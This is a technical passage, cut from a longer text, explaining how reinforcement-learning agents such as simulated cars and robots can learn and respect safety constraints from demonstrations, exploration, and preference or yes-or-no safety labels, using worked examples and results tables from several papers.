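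This cost counts only the first failure, so a robot that has entered the unsafe area has no further incentive to avoid it during that run. The designer can end the run at the first failure or add a second cost that counts every unsafe step.

Other limits require the agent to remember more. McMahan considers limits on the chance that a total cost exceeds a budget B, and adds the running total to the state. A feature at the last step then equals 1 if the total is above B. Suppose the delivery robot has 10,000 positions and should rarely pass more than ten people. It needs to distinguish the counts from 0 to 10 and "more than 10", which gives 120,000 states. The number of states grows quickly when there are several costs or when costs can take many values. McMahan notes that the best policy under these limits is hard to compute even when the agent may randomize, unlike under limits on expected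 cost.

A policy doesn't need memory when the constraints are limits on expected totals. Szepesvári shows that for any policy, however much of the past it uses, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and costs.

Restoring the linear form doesn't let a fixed penalty replace the safety constraint. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example with two actions. One is always safe and reaches the target half the time. The other is more likely to reach the target but enters an unsafe state with probability 0.4. If the agent must be safe with probability at least 0.9, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. With a fixed penalty for entering the unsafe state, the agent would take the risky action always or never, except at the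 one penalty value where it is indifferent between the two actions.

Wagner and colleagues also cover rules about the order of events, such as "if signal A occurs, do B". They add a small automaton to the state to track the rule, then solve a linear program. If the agent must satisfy the rule with probability 1, it doesn't need to randomize. With a lower threshold, the best strategy may be to pick one of two policies at random at the start, a safer one or a more effective one, and follow it for the whole run. The agent can then meet a 90% safety requirement by taking all its risk in a few runs.

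## Learning linear safety constraints from safe drivers at a junction

Keeping a safety limit separate from the reward only helps if someone can state the limit. This is hard at a road junction, where drivers keep a reasonable speed and distance without putting a number on either. Lindner and colleagues therefore learn the limits from driving behaviour, using a method called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). It uses demonstrations from drivers with different destinations and preferred speeds, and it doesn't require knowing any driver's reward. It assumes that all the drivers respect the same limits, and that each limit caps the expected total of a cost that is linear in known features.

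The two-action examples showed that standard IRL can learn unsafe policies from such drivers, and that a single penalty may not fit all their tasks. CoCoRL avoids both problems because it infers neither a reward nor a penalty.

### Mixtures of safe policies are safe

Suppose policies π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the limit v·μ ≤ d. An agent that follows π₁ on a share λ of its runs and π₂ on the rest has an expected cost of

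v·[λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂)] = λ v·μ(π₁) + (1 − λ) v·μ(π₂) ≤ λd + (1 − λ)d = d.

The mixture is therefore safe too. The argument works for any v and d, so the mixture satisfies every limit, even though the learner knows none of them. Repeating the argument extends the result to mixtures of any number of demonstrations. The feature expectations of these mixtures form the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature expectations. With two features, each demonstration is a point, and the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

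Expected cost depends only on feature expectations, so any policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is safe, even if it doesn't behave like any of the demonstrators.

### Three drivers and two features

Suppose the two features count time steps above the speed limit and time steps too close to another car. Per trip, driver A averages (1, 1), driver B averages (5, 1) and driver C averages (1, 4). The convex hull of these points is a triangle, and each side becomes a constraint.

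The side from B to C runs in the direction (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to (3, 4). With x for speeding steps and y for close steps, 3x + 4y equals 19 at both B and C and 7 at A, so the triangle lies where 3x + 4y ≤ 19.

| Side | Cost weights | Threshold | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | (0, −1) | −1 | At least one close step |
| A to C | (−1, 0) | −1 | At least one speeding step |
| B to C | (3, 4) | 19 | 3x + 4y is at most 19 |

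A driver with a new destination now solves an ordinary CMDP with these three constraints and a new reward. A policy with feature expectations (3, 2) scores 17 on the last constraint, so it is allowed. A mix of one half B, one third C and one sixth A has the same feature expectations. A policy with feature expectations (4, 3) scores 24, which violates the constraint.

If the real limits are five speeding steps and four close steps, the policy at (4, 3) is safe and the learner has rejected it needlessly. But the demonstrations are also consistent with a real limit of 3x + 4y ≤ 19, which would make that policy unsafe. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every policy outside the hull, some set of rewards and limits makes all the demonstrators optimal and that policy unsafe. Without further assumptions, the hull is therefore the largest set of policies guaranteed to be safe.

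The triangle also excludes a perfect driver at (0, 0), who never speeds and never follows too closely. If the designer knows that more of either feature never makes driving safer, the true cost weights can't be negative. Any policy with no more of each feature than some point in the triangle is then also safe, including the perfect driver's. CoCoRL doesn't make this assumption.

In practice, the algorithm starts from one random demonstration and repeatedly adds the one farthest from the current hull, until all the others are close to the hull. Leaving out the remaining demonstrations makes the hull slightly smaller, which doesn't affect safety, and gives the final CMDP fewer constraints.

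### What each guarantee needs

| Guarantee | Costs | Demonstrators | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy in the hull is safe | Linear in known features | Safe | Any |
| With enough demonstrations, the hull contains a best safe policy for a new task | Linear in known features | Safe, and optimal or nearly so | Linear in the same features, with new tasks drawn like the old ones |

The safety guarantee also requires exact feature expectations, while a learner usually has to estimate them from recorded trips. If a cost lies between 0 and 1 at each step, its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). With n limits and N demonstrators, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then shows that

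m ≥ log(nN/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

trips per demonstrator keep every policy in the estimated hull within ε of every limit, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound that Lindner and colleagues publish has k/(1 − γ), where k is the number of features, in place of 1/(1 − γ)². A step in their proof omits a square, so their bound asks for too few trips when γ is close to 1.

For four limits, 200 drivers, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula above requires about 1,900 trips from each driver, more than most real drivers would supply. The learner doesn't need these estimates if every recorded trip respects the limits by itself, because each trip's feature totals can then serve as a safe point. Otherwise, the learner can draw a confidence region around each estimate and keep only the points that lie in the hull for all possible true values within these regions. This restores exact safety with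 high probability, but there may be no points left.

The convergence guarantee relies on demonstrations revealing corners of the true safe set. An optimal demonstrator typically reveals one, because some corner is optimal whenever the reward is linear in the features. Once the demonstrations include the corners that are optimal for likely tasks, the hull contains a best policy for each of those tasks.

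The number of corners can grow steeply with the number of features. If each feature has a lower and an upper limit, the safe set is a box, and each way of choosing one limit per feature gives a corner. A box has 16 corners with four features, 1,024 with ten and more than a million with twenty. With n limits on k features, there can be on the order of n^⌊k/2⌋ corners, where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. Physical limits on what a car can do add more sides and corners.

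To leave at most a 5% chance that the hull misses the best policy, the theorem for optimal demonstrators requires about 1,800 demonstrations for 16 corners and 203,000 for 1,024. If demonstrators are only noisily optimal, the bound can exceed 10¹⁸ demonstrations even with four features. These are worst-case figures, and the experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In simple tests with a single state, the number needed rose with the number of features but hardly changed with the number of limits.

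Lindner and colleagues also show how optimal demonstrations can identify policies that must be unsafe. In the example, driver A scores at least as high as B and C under A's own reward, so neither of that reward's weights can be positive. If at least one is negative, the perfect driver at (0, 0) would score higher than A. Since A didn't drive that way, the method treats (0, 0) as out of reach for any safe policy. But A may have sped briefly to save time, and time isn't one of the two features. Unlike the safety of the hull, this conclusion depends on the reward being linear in the listed features.

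### Gridworlds

The first tests used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells, 10 cells that the agent could visit only to a limited extent, and four constraints. The agent sometimes moved at random instead of as intended. Lindner and colleagues ran 100 random seeds in each of three settings: the same kind of task as in the demonstrations, new goal cells, and a new grid without random moves.

The experiments compared CoCoRL with three versions of IRL. The first averages the rewards inferred from all the demonstrations and adds the result to the new task's reward. The second infers a separate reward for each demonstrator plus a shared penalty. The third receives the demonstrators' true rewards and infers only the penalty. A fourth baseline stores the demonstrators' actual policies and picks the best one for the new reward, so it performs better than any real imitation method could.

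CoCoRL produced safe policies in all three settings and approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. The IRL methods violated the constraints. In the setting without transfer, the IRL method with known rewards achieved a high return but stayed unsafe. The other two eventually became safe, but their returns were lower than they could have been.

The imitation baseline performed exactly as well as CoCoRL when only the goals changed. The features in these tests were the entries of the occupancy measure, so every reward was linear in them. A linear reward is always highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration. But in the grid without random moves, the stored policies visited cells at different rates and broke the limits. CoCoRL trained a new policy for that grid under the learned limits.

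### The junction

The driving tests used a simulated four-way junction. The car could speed up, slow down, and turn left, turn right or go straight. Its reward depended on its destination, speed and heading, and four other features marked undesirable events. Each had a limit on how often it could occur:

| Event | Permitted share of steps |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the speed limit | 20% |
| Driving too close to another car | 20% |
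| Colliding with another car | 5% |
| Leaving the road | 10% |

"Safe" therefore means staying within these averages, so a policy that spends 4% of its steps in collision would count as safe. Lindner and colleagues took all the demonstrations from simulated drivers, whose policies they had optimized under these limits.

The researchers searched for a policy by sampling many settings of a simple driving controller and ranking them by the number of broken limits, then by the size of the violations, and finally by return. They then sampled new settings around the best ones and repeated the process. When this search found no policy inside the hull, CoCoRL used a policy that keeps the car still before the junction, which is safe but gets no reward. Every policy the search found inside the hull was in fact safe.

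Each setting was run with five seeds. CoCoRL consistently kept violations low, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned a high return. The IRL baseline earned a decent return and usually avoided crashes, but it often ignored the limits on speed and distance to other cars because these constraints conflicted with its reward.

In one transfer test, all the demonstrators turned left or right and the new task was to go straight. CoCoRL drove safely and did much better than imitation, which had no policy for going straight. IRL broke the limits much more often than it did without transfer, probably because the size of its penalty no longer suited the reward. In another test, the surrounding drivers were defensive during the demonstrations and aggressive afterwards. CoCoRL's policies remained safe, but the imitated policies became unsafe. On the original task, imitation did better than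 CoCoRL because it had perfect copies of the demonstrators' policies and didn't need to search for one.

The choice of features made the junction task easier. There were nine features, but the learner built its hull from only the four that the true limits used. If it had used all nine, every demonstration of a left or right turn would have had a total of zero for "arrived by going straight". Every point in the hull would then have had zero for that feature too, so the constraints would have forbidden going straight. Lindner and colleagues note that using all the features requires a larger and more diverse set of demonstrations. Using only the four in the transfer test effectively built in the assumption that the destination does not affect safety.

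### Inferring constraints when the reward is known

Most research on inverse constraint learning, the task of inferring constraints from demonstrations, assumes that the learner knows the reward. If a demonstrator avoids an action that would have earned more reward, a constraint may be the reason.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) apply this idea to the trajectory model of maximum entropy IRL in a deterministic environment. They look for states, actions or features that the demonstrator must avoid altogether. Forbidding a state removes every trajectory through it. If the removed trajectories had a total probability of q, each remaining one becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely.

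Suppose drivers following the known reward would take a certain side street on 60% of trips, but none of the ten recorded trips uses it. Forbidding the street makes each recorded trip 2.5 times as likely, and all ten together about 9,500 times as likely. Forbidding another unused street that drivers would take on only 5% of trips makes the ten trips together only 1.7 times as likely, so forbidding the side street explains the recorded trips better.

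The algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that raises the likelihood most, as *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. It needs a stopping rule because the likelihood rises at least slightly whenever it forbids a street that drivers might have used but didn't. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an objective that subtracts a penalty for the number of constraints.

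If one careless driver uses the forbidden street, Scobee and Sastry's method can no longer infer that the street is forbidden. In CoCoRL, a single unsafe demonstration can become a corner of the hull, which then includes unsafe policies.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), address the tendency to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. They learn one constraint shared by several tasks with known rewards. One part of the algorithm searches for the constraint that most separates the learner's policies from the experts', while the other trains the best policy for each task under the current constraint. Behaviour missing from one task's demonstrations may appear in another's, so the learner is less likely to forbid it.

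To recover the constraint exactly when there are finitely many states and actions, Kim and colleagues still require as many suitably different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must keep each expert from earning more reward. A grid with 100 cells and five actions would need 500 experts. They therefore also prove a weaker result, that with enough randomly drawn tasks, the learned constraint works well on average for new tasks of the same kind.

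CoCoRL has been criticized for making the learner replay mixtures of old behaviour, which could be far from optimal on a new task. This criticism is accurate when the features are the full occupancy measure, as in the gridworlds, but it is too strong for the junction, where a car that goes straight can have the same four safety totals as a mix of cars that turn. Methods that rely on known rewards have a different weakness, because an error in the reward can look like a constraint. For example, a driver who avoids the side street because it is bumpy gives the same evidence as one who avoids it because it is closed.

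Two works from 2026 replace explicit lists of constraints with more flexible models. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn a model of the system's dynamics from safe demonstrations, then use it to generate nearby behaviour with a higher reward. If the demonstrators were locally optimal, a constraint must have ruled that behaviour out, so it can serve as an example of a violation without anyone carrying it out. A neural network learns the constraint from these examples and from mathematical conditions for optimality. In simulated robot tasks, the method gave safer results with less data than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. The main version assumes that the reward is known.

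In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) observe the rewards but don't try to recover a cost function. They estimate how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations, and they keep the values of actions in unfamiliar states from rising above those in nearby demonstrated states. They worry that scoring whole trajectories can make an agent too cautious. If the score is the product of the scores for each step, 100 steps that each look 99% safe score only 0.37. But a high reward can also draw the agent through states whose safety is uncertain. Scoring individual steps lets the agent learn to return to familiar states after leaving them.

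| Method | Reward | What it learns | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | Unknown | Linear limits on expected totals | Safe |
| Scobee and Sastry | Known | Forbidden states, actions or features | Safe, and better trajectories more likely |
| Kim and colleagues | Known for each task | A shared cost function from a chosen class | Safe; also optimal for exact recovery |
| Zhang and colleagues | Known in the main version | A neural network limit for every step | Safe and locally optimal |
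| Papadopoulos and Vouros | Observed | A policy, without an explicit cost | Safe |

### Exploring without breaking the limit

An agent without demonstrations has to learn the cost by acting, and it may need to stay safe while learning. A linear cost helps because each measurement also gives information about actions the agent hasn't tried.

Suppose the agent measures a noisy cost after each action and fits cost weights v̂ by least squares. Let A be the sum of φφᵀ over all past actions, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. A confidence set contains all the weights v that are close enough to the estimate:

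(v − v̂)ᵀA(v − v̂) ≤ β²,

where β is large enough that the set contains the true weights with high probability. The highest cost that any weights in the set give to an action with features φ is

v̂·φ + β√(φᵀA⁻¹φ).

The agent takes the action only if this upper bound is within the limit. The square root is small for combinations of features that the agent has tried often and large for unfamiliar ones.

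For example, let the features be the speed and sharpness of a turn. Suppose v̂ = (0.3, 0.2), β = 2, the limit is 0.6, and A is diagonal with entries 100 and 4.

| Features of the action | Estimated cost | Upper bound | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.20 | 1.20 | No |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.54 | Yes |

The action with features (0, 1) has the lowest estimated cost, but the agent has too little experience of sharp turns to risk taking it. The agent can instead take the third action, which includes a little sharpness. Alternating between this action and the familiar one gradually lets the agent estimate the two weights separately and lowers the upper bound on the cost of sharper turns.

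Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, build this test into a full learning algorithm. Their cost limit applies at every step, and they assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in the same known features. They also assume that the agent knows a safe action in every state, and that this action's cost is known and strictly below the limit. If the agent doesn't know the cost, it can repeat the action to estimate the gap between the cost and the limit, but a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many repetitions.

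With high probability, the algorithm never breaks the limit. The total reward it loses compared with the best safe policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions, so the average loss per action approaches zero. This growth rate nearly matches that of the best algorithms that ignore safety. The agent is cautious about which actions it allows but optimistic about their rewards, which gives it a reason to explore within the safe set.

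*Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) considers a robot that can sense features of nearby states before it enters them. Earlier methods often assumed that neighbouring states are about equally safe, which fails when a pedestrian stands in one of them. The paper instead models a state's safety as an increasing function, such as the logistic function, of a weighted sum of its features, and requires this value to stay above a threshold. Before entering a state, the robot also checks that it can return from it, because a safe state may have no safe exit.

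Their guarantee requires a finite set of states, known, deterministic transitions, a starting area known to be safe, well-behaved measurement noise and enough initial data to fit the model. Under these assumptions, all visited states are safe with high probability, and the policy is close to optimal on all but a limited number of steps.

In a 25 by 25 grid with five features, the robot saw a 7 by 7 area in front of it and started with ten safety measurements. It took no unsafe actions, compared with an average of 3.4 for a similar learner that ignored safety and 49 for random movement. A wider field of view made learning faster. Without an extra rule, the robot often got stuck in low-reward areas because its target states weren't yet known to be safe. The rule sends it to uncertain but safe states to gather information.

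Wachi and colleagues then tested their method on a task in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Over 200 runs, the method again took no unsafe actions, while three deep reinforcement learning methods earned similar rewards but made mistakes during training. However, Wachi and colleagues had to divide the continuous environment into 50 by 50 cells, and they describe their method as still far from practical for real continuous problems.

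### When a relevant feature is missing

Both uses of linear costs lose their guarantees if the features leave out something that affects safety. For CoCoRL, we can calculate how much can go wrong. Suppose the true cost also includes u times a missing feature, and let z(π) be that feature's expected total. If a policy's known features match a mix of demonstrators with shares λᵢ, then

C(π) = Σ λᵢ C(πᵢ) + u[z(π) − Σ λᵢ z(πᵢ)] ≤ d + u[z(π) − Σ λᵢ z(πᵢ)].

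How far a policy can exceed the limit depends on how much it differs from the mix on the missing feature. Suppose none of the three drivers in the example ever enters an occupied pedestrian crossing, and no feature records this. A new policy at (3, 2) is in the triangle, but if it averages two steps on occupied crossings and u = 1, it can exceed the limit by up to 2. Driving through occupied crossings may also save time, so training can favour it. An agent that picks one of the three drivers at random and copies that driver's policy exactly avoids this problem in the same environment, because its total for the missing feature equals the average of the drivers' totals.

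Exploration fails in a similar way. Suppose driving over a crossing has a cost of 0.2 when it is empty and 1 when it is occupied. The crossing is occupied one time in ten, and the features are the same in both cases. The average cost is then 0.28. With more data, the upper bound approaches this average, so an agent with a limit of 0.6 eventually classifies driving over the crossing as safe, even when it is occupied.

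## Learning a cost when harm is rare and severe

A limit on average cost can allow rare, severe harm even when the learner knows every feature. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise costs nothing, while another always costs exactly 1. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both satisfy a limit of 1. But in the worst 1% of runs, the first policy costs 100 and the second still costs 1.

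### Measuring the worst runs

The average cost over the worst share α of runs is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a total cost C, it equals

CVaR(C) = the minimum over z of z + E[max(0, C − z)] / α.

The best z is the cost at which the worst fraction α of runs begins. The second term adds the average amount by which those runs exceed z. With α = 0.01, the first policy has a CVaR of 100, reached at z = 100, and the second has a CVaR of 1, reached at z = 1.

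CVaR is not linear in the occupancy measure. For example, a policy with a 2% chance of a cost of 100 has a CVaR of 100, and a policy that never incurs a cost has a CVaR of 0. If an agent tosses a coin before each run to choose between them, its occupancy measure is halfway between theirs. Its CVaR is still 100, because it has a 1% chance of a cost of 100, whereas a linear measure would give 50.

Two policies can have the same occupancy measure but different CVaRs, because the occupancy measure contains only averages. Suppose there is one state, each run has 100 steps, and a risky action has a cost of 1. One policy takes the risky action at every step on 1% of runs, and another takes it once on every run. Without discounting, their occupancy measures are the same, but their CVaRs are 100 and 1.

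Adding the running total of the cost to the state solves this problem, as it did for limits on the chance of exceeding a budget. For a fixed z, we can then use a feature that equals max(0, C − z) at the last step and 0 before it. The objective is linear in the new occupancy measure, but the designer has to search over z as well as policies. Changing the reward on the original states isn't enough. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that no per-step reward can reproduce a curved function of the return, and economists usually model risk aversion with such a function.

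### Correct rankings with the wrong average

Rare harm also makes a cost harder to learn. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) present Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), which learns a safety limit from comparisons between runs. They object to restricting the cost to a simple class such as linear functions, because real safety requirements can be complex and subjective, so they use a neural network.

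PbCRL limits expected cost, not CVaR, so even with a perfectly learned cost it would accept both policies above. It addresses a different problem, which is that the average is hard to estimate when costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that most runs have a low cost and a few have a very high one. Li and colleagues explain the heavy tail by the fact that one accident often leads to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous place a moment later.

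Fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers the order of costs more reliably than their size. If one run costs 5 more than another, the model predicts that the lower-cost run will be preferred with probability 0.993. A gap of 50 raises this to almost exactly 1, so the answers barely help distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 50. A flexible network can therefore rank every run correctly and still place the highest costs too close to the others.

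Suppose the true limit is an average cost of 20, and the learned cost is scaled so that its limit is 0:

| Kind of run | Share of runs | True cost | Learned cost | Learned cost with unsafe runs raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 60% | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Slightly over | 30% | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Far over | 10% | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | 23.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The learned cost ranks all three kinds of run correctly and puts each on the right side of the limit. But the policy's average learned cost is below 0, so the agent classifies the policy as safe even though its true average cost exceeds the limit. Raising the learned cost of every unsafe run by 1 corrects this error.

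### The dead zone

For each pair of runs, PbCRL's evaluator says which is safer and whether each is within the limit. Li and colleagues treat the second answer as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is 0, so nobody has to state the limit as a number. Under the model, a run with learned cost Ĉ is safe with probability σ(−Ĉ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

A run labelled unsafe normally adds −log σ(Ĉ) to the training loss. PbCRL changes this to −log σ(Ĉ − δ), where δ is the width of a "dead zone" above the limit, so the loss becomes small only when Ĉ is well above δ. At Ĉ = 2, for example, setting δ = 1 increases the size of the gradient with respect to Ĉ from 1 − σ(2) = 0.12 to 1 − σ(1) = 0.27, which pushes the estimated cost up more strongly.

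The proof that this produces a heavier tail compares the two losses step by step. With learning rate η, one training step changes an unsafe run's cost to

F(Ĉ) = Ĉ + η(1 − σ(Ĉ)) without the dead zone, and
G(Ĉ) = Ĉ + η(1 − σ(Ĉ − δ)) with it.

For any given Ĉ, G is larger than F. G also increases with Ĉ as long as η is below 4, because the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4. If both versions start from the same cost, the dead zone version therefore has a higher cost after one step. Its cost stays higher because every later step applies the larger update to a cost that is already higher. Every unsafe run therefore has a higher learned cost with the dead zone, so more runs lie above any high threshold.

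This result is limited because its proof treats each run's cost as a separate number that depends only on the safety labels, whereas in practice one network produces all the costs and must also fit the comparisons. The result also doesn't show that the worst runs stand out from the mildly unsafe ones, since adding the same constant to the cost of every unsafe run would satisfy it.

The dead zone also doesn't show how severe the worst runs are. If the runs far over the limit in the table had a cost of 30 instead of 100, the evaluator would give the same answers. The true average would be 16.5, so the policy would be safe, but it would still be rejected under the raised costs. The choice of δ is therefore partly an assumption about how severe the worst runs are.

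### The signal-to-noise term and the two training stages

A cost that hardly varies between runs gives the agent little guidance on how to improve. PbCRL therefore adds the term

−ζ · Var(Ĉ) / H

to the loss, where Var(Ĉ) is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, H is the entropy of the preference labels and ζ is a small weight. Li and colleagues show that a larger variance raises an upper bound on the size of the policy's gradient. A higher upper bound permits stronger gradients but doesn't guarantee them.

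The weight ζ has to be small. Doubling all the learned costs quadruples the variance but at most doubles the other losses, so nothing in the formula stops the costs from growing without limit. In the Goal navigation task, ζ = 0.001 gave a final return of 23.4, compared with 20.7 without the variance term, at nearly the same true cost. With ζ = 0.01, training became unstable and the return fell to 6.5.

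The cost network first learns from 18,000 labelled queries about recorded runs, with δ fixed. During policy training, another 2,000 queries about the agent's own runs update the network, and PbCRL also adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. This adjustment accounts for how often the agent breaks the limit, but not by how much. In the table, 40% of runs are unsafe whether the worst ones cost 30 or 100.

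The second stage improved safety. With only the recorded runs, the agent's average cost was 22.7 in Goal, where the limit was 20, and 37.5 in a task called Push, where the limit was 35. The full method reduced these costs to 18.5 and 34.9.

### Results for reward and safety

The main tests used six simulated robot tasks. In three of them, a robot had to move forward quickly without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, Goal, Push and Button, it had to reach a target, push a box or press the right button while avoiding obstacles. Each step above the speed limit or collision had a cost of 1.

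Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with three baselines. PPO-Lag is given the true cost and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. PPO-BT learns a neural cost with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), introduced in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), learns from yes-or-no safety labels. Every method that learned a cost had 20,000 queries, answered by a program with access to the true cost. The table shows return, then true cost, averaged over five seeds.

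| Task (cost limit) | PPO-Lag, true cost known | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2619 / 4.8 | 2367 / 4.7 | 2494 / 5.6 | 2084 / 3.3 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3057 / 4.9 | 2659 / 4.6 | 2807 / 4.9 | 2415 / 3.7 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5876 / 5.0 | 5247 / 4.9 | 5948 / 5.9 | 4816 / 4.1 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
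| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

PbCRL kept its average cost within the limit in all six tasks and earned more reward than RLSF in each. PPO-BT exceeded the limit in five tasks, but in Walker2d it stayed within the limit and earned more reward than PbCRL. When Li and colleagues set the limit to 20 for every task, PbCRL slightly exceeded it in HalfCheetah and Push.

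PbCRL also met the limits in two driving tasks and did better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry cost in a small language model test. In one of the driving tasks, PPO-BT broke the limit even though its learned cost distribution was almost as close to the true one as PbCRL's (a distance of 6.0, compared with 5.9), so a better match to the tail can't fully explain why only PbCRL met the limit there.

The test conditions favour learning in two ways. The recorded runs in the robot and driving tasks came from an agent trained on the true cost, and such an agent wouldn't exist if the cost were unknown. The main results also use error-free labels. With 10% of preference labels wrong in Goal, PbCRL's cost distribution was closer to the true one than PPO-BT's (a distance of 36.8 against 60.1). With 30% wrong, it was slightly farther away (82.8 against 79.6).

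### What the neural network contributes

PbCRL differs from a linear method in both its cost model and its preference model, but only the change to the preference model has been tested directly. Li and colleagues kept the same network and varied the dead zone, δ. At δ = 0, the safety loss is the ordinary one.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in Goal (limit 20) | 28.1 | 27.5 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
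| Return in Goal | 24.6 | 24.8 | 23.4 | 22.5 |
| Cost in Push (limit 35) | 42.5 | 40.3 | 34.9 | 30.9 |
| Return in Push | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The network alone exceeds both limits, and adding the dead zone brings it back within them. The safety improvement in these tasks therefore comes from the changed preference model. No experiment replaces the network with a weighted sum, so the benefit of a nonlinear cost is unknown.

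The benefit could be zero if the right features were available. In all six robot tasks, the true cost is a weighted sum of a single feature, which equals 1 at a violation and has a weight of 1. The heavy tail comes from violations clustering in certain runs, and this linear cost reproduces it exactly. The network is useful for recognizing collisions from raw readings (60 in Goal, 76 in Push and Button).

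The dead zone doesn't need a neural network either. If Ĉ = v·Φ(τ) − d, the losses for comparisons and safety labels are convex in the weights v and the limit d, like the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for a linear reward. Guaranteeing convexity would require dropping the signal-to-noise term, because subtracting a variance can make a loss nonconvex.

### Yes-or-no safety labels

RLSF uses simpler feedback. The program divides a run into segments, and an evaluator watches the run and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The method assumes that each state-action pair has a cost of either 0 or 1 and that the designer knows the limit on the total cost.

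A segment is safe only if all its steps are safe, so the natural model multiplies each step's probability of being safe. Over long segments this product shrinks towards zero, a problem that also worried Papadopoulos and Vouros, and the gradients become unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train a network to classify single steps. With enough data, the network's estimate for a step approaches the fraction of that step's appearances that were in safe segments. The learned cost is 1 if this fraction is below a half.

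An unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so it always gets a cost of 1. A safe step can also get a cost of 1 by mistake, for example when a harmless stretch of road appears in ten segments and six of them contain a collision elsewhere. Errors therefore only make the agent more cautious, and any policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. This guarantee requires correct labels, feedback on every state-action pair and a classifier that reaches the ideal solution.

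Excess caution can also persist because an agent that avoids an area wrongly marked as unsafe collects no new runs there, so the evaluator never gets to correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues ask for labels mainly on runs that contain unfamiliar states. This reduces the evaluator's work but can't correct errors about places the agent no longer visits.

The number of labels depends heavily on segment length. In a task called Circle, RLSF needed about 890 labels for a simple robot, one for each whole run. In Goal, contact with an obstacle is so brief that Chirra and colleagues used an automatic script to label every step of 7,892 runs, each 1,000 steps long, which gave nearly 7.9 million labels. RLSF then achieved a return of 24.7 at a cost of 35, within that experiment's limit of 40, compared with a return of 26.2 for the best run with a known cost. RLSF's return of only 5.8 in the comparison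 with PbCRL is probably due to coarser labels and a stricter limit as much as to the method itself.

RLSF assigns the same cost to every unsafe step, so it can't distinguish scraping a bollard from hitting a person. It can limit how often unsafe steps occur, but information about their severity has to come from another source.

### Letting the gravest reason decide

People can express severity by giving a reason for each preference. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) train a racing car this way. They build a simulator from recorded drives, and a person drives in it to produce more examples, including crashes. The person then compares pairs of 20-step clips and names the most serious reason for each preference: a collision with another car, a pothole, driving on grass, or none of these. If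 a clip shows both a collision and driving on grass, only the collision counts.

Each reason has a weight μ between 0.5 and 1, which serves as the target probability in the Bradley–Terry model. A weight of μ corresponds to a reward gap of log(μ/(1 − μ)) between the clips, so a weight of 0.75 gives a gap of 1.1 and a weight of 0.98 gives a gap of 3.9. A weight of 1 would require an infinite gap, so lowering it even slightly makes the target gap finite.

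If we apply the same priority to whole runs, the run with fewer collisions always ranks higher. Potholes matter only when two runs have the same number of collisions, and grass matters only when they also have the same number of potholes. We can try to reproduce this ranking with a weighted sum. Let a step on grass cost 1, and suppose a 20-step clip contains at most two potholes. A pothole must then cost at least 21 to outweigh 20 steps on grass, and a collision must cost at least 63 to outweigh two potholes and 20 steps on grass.

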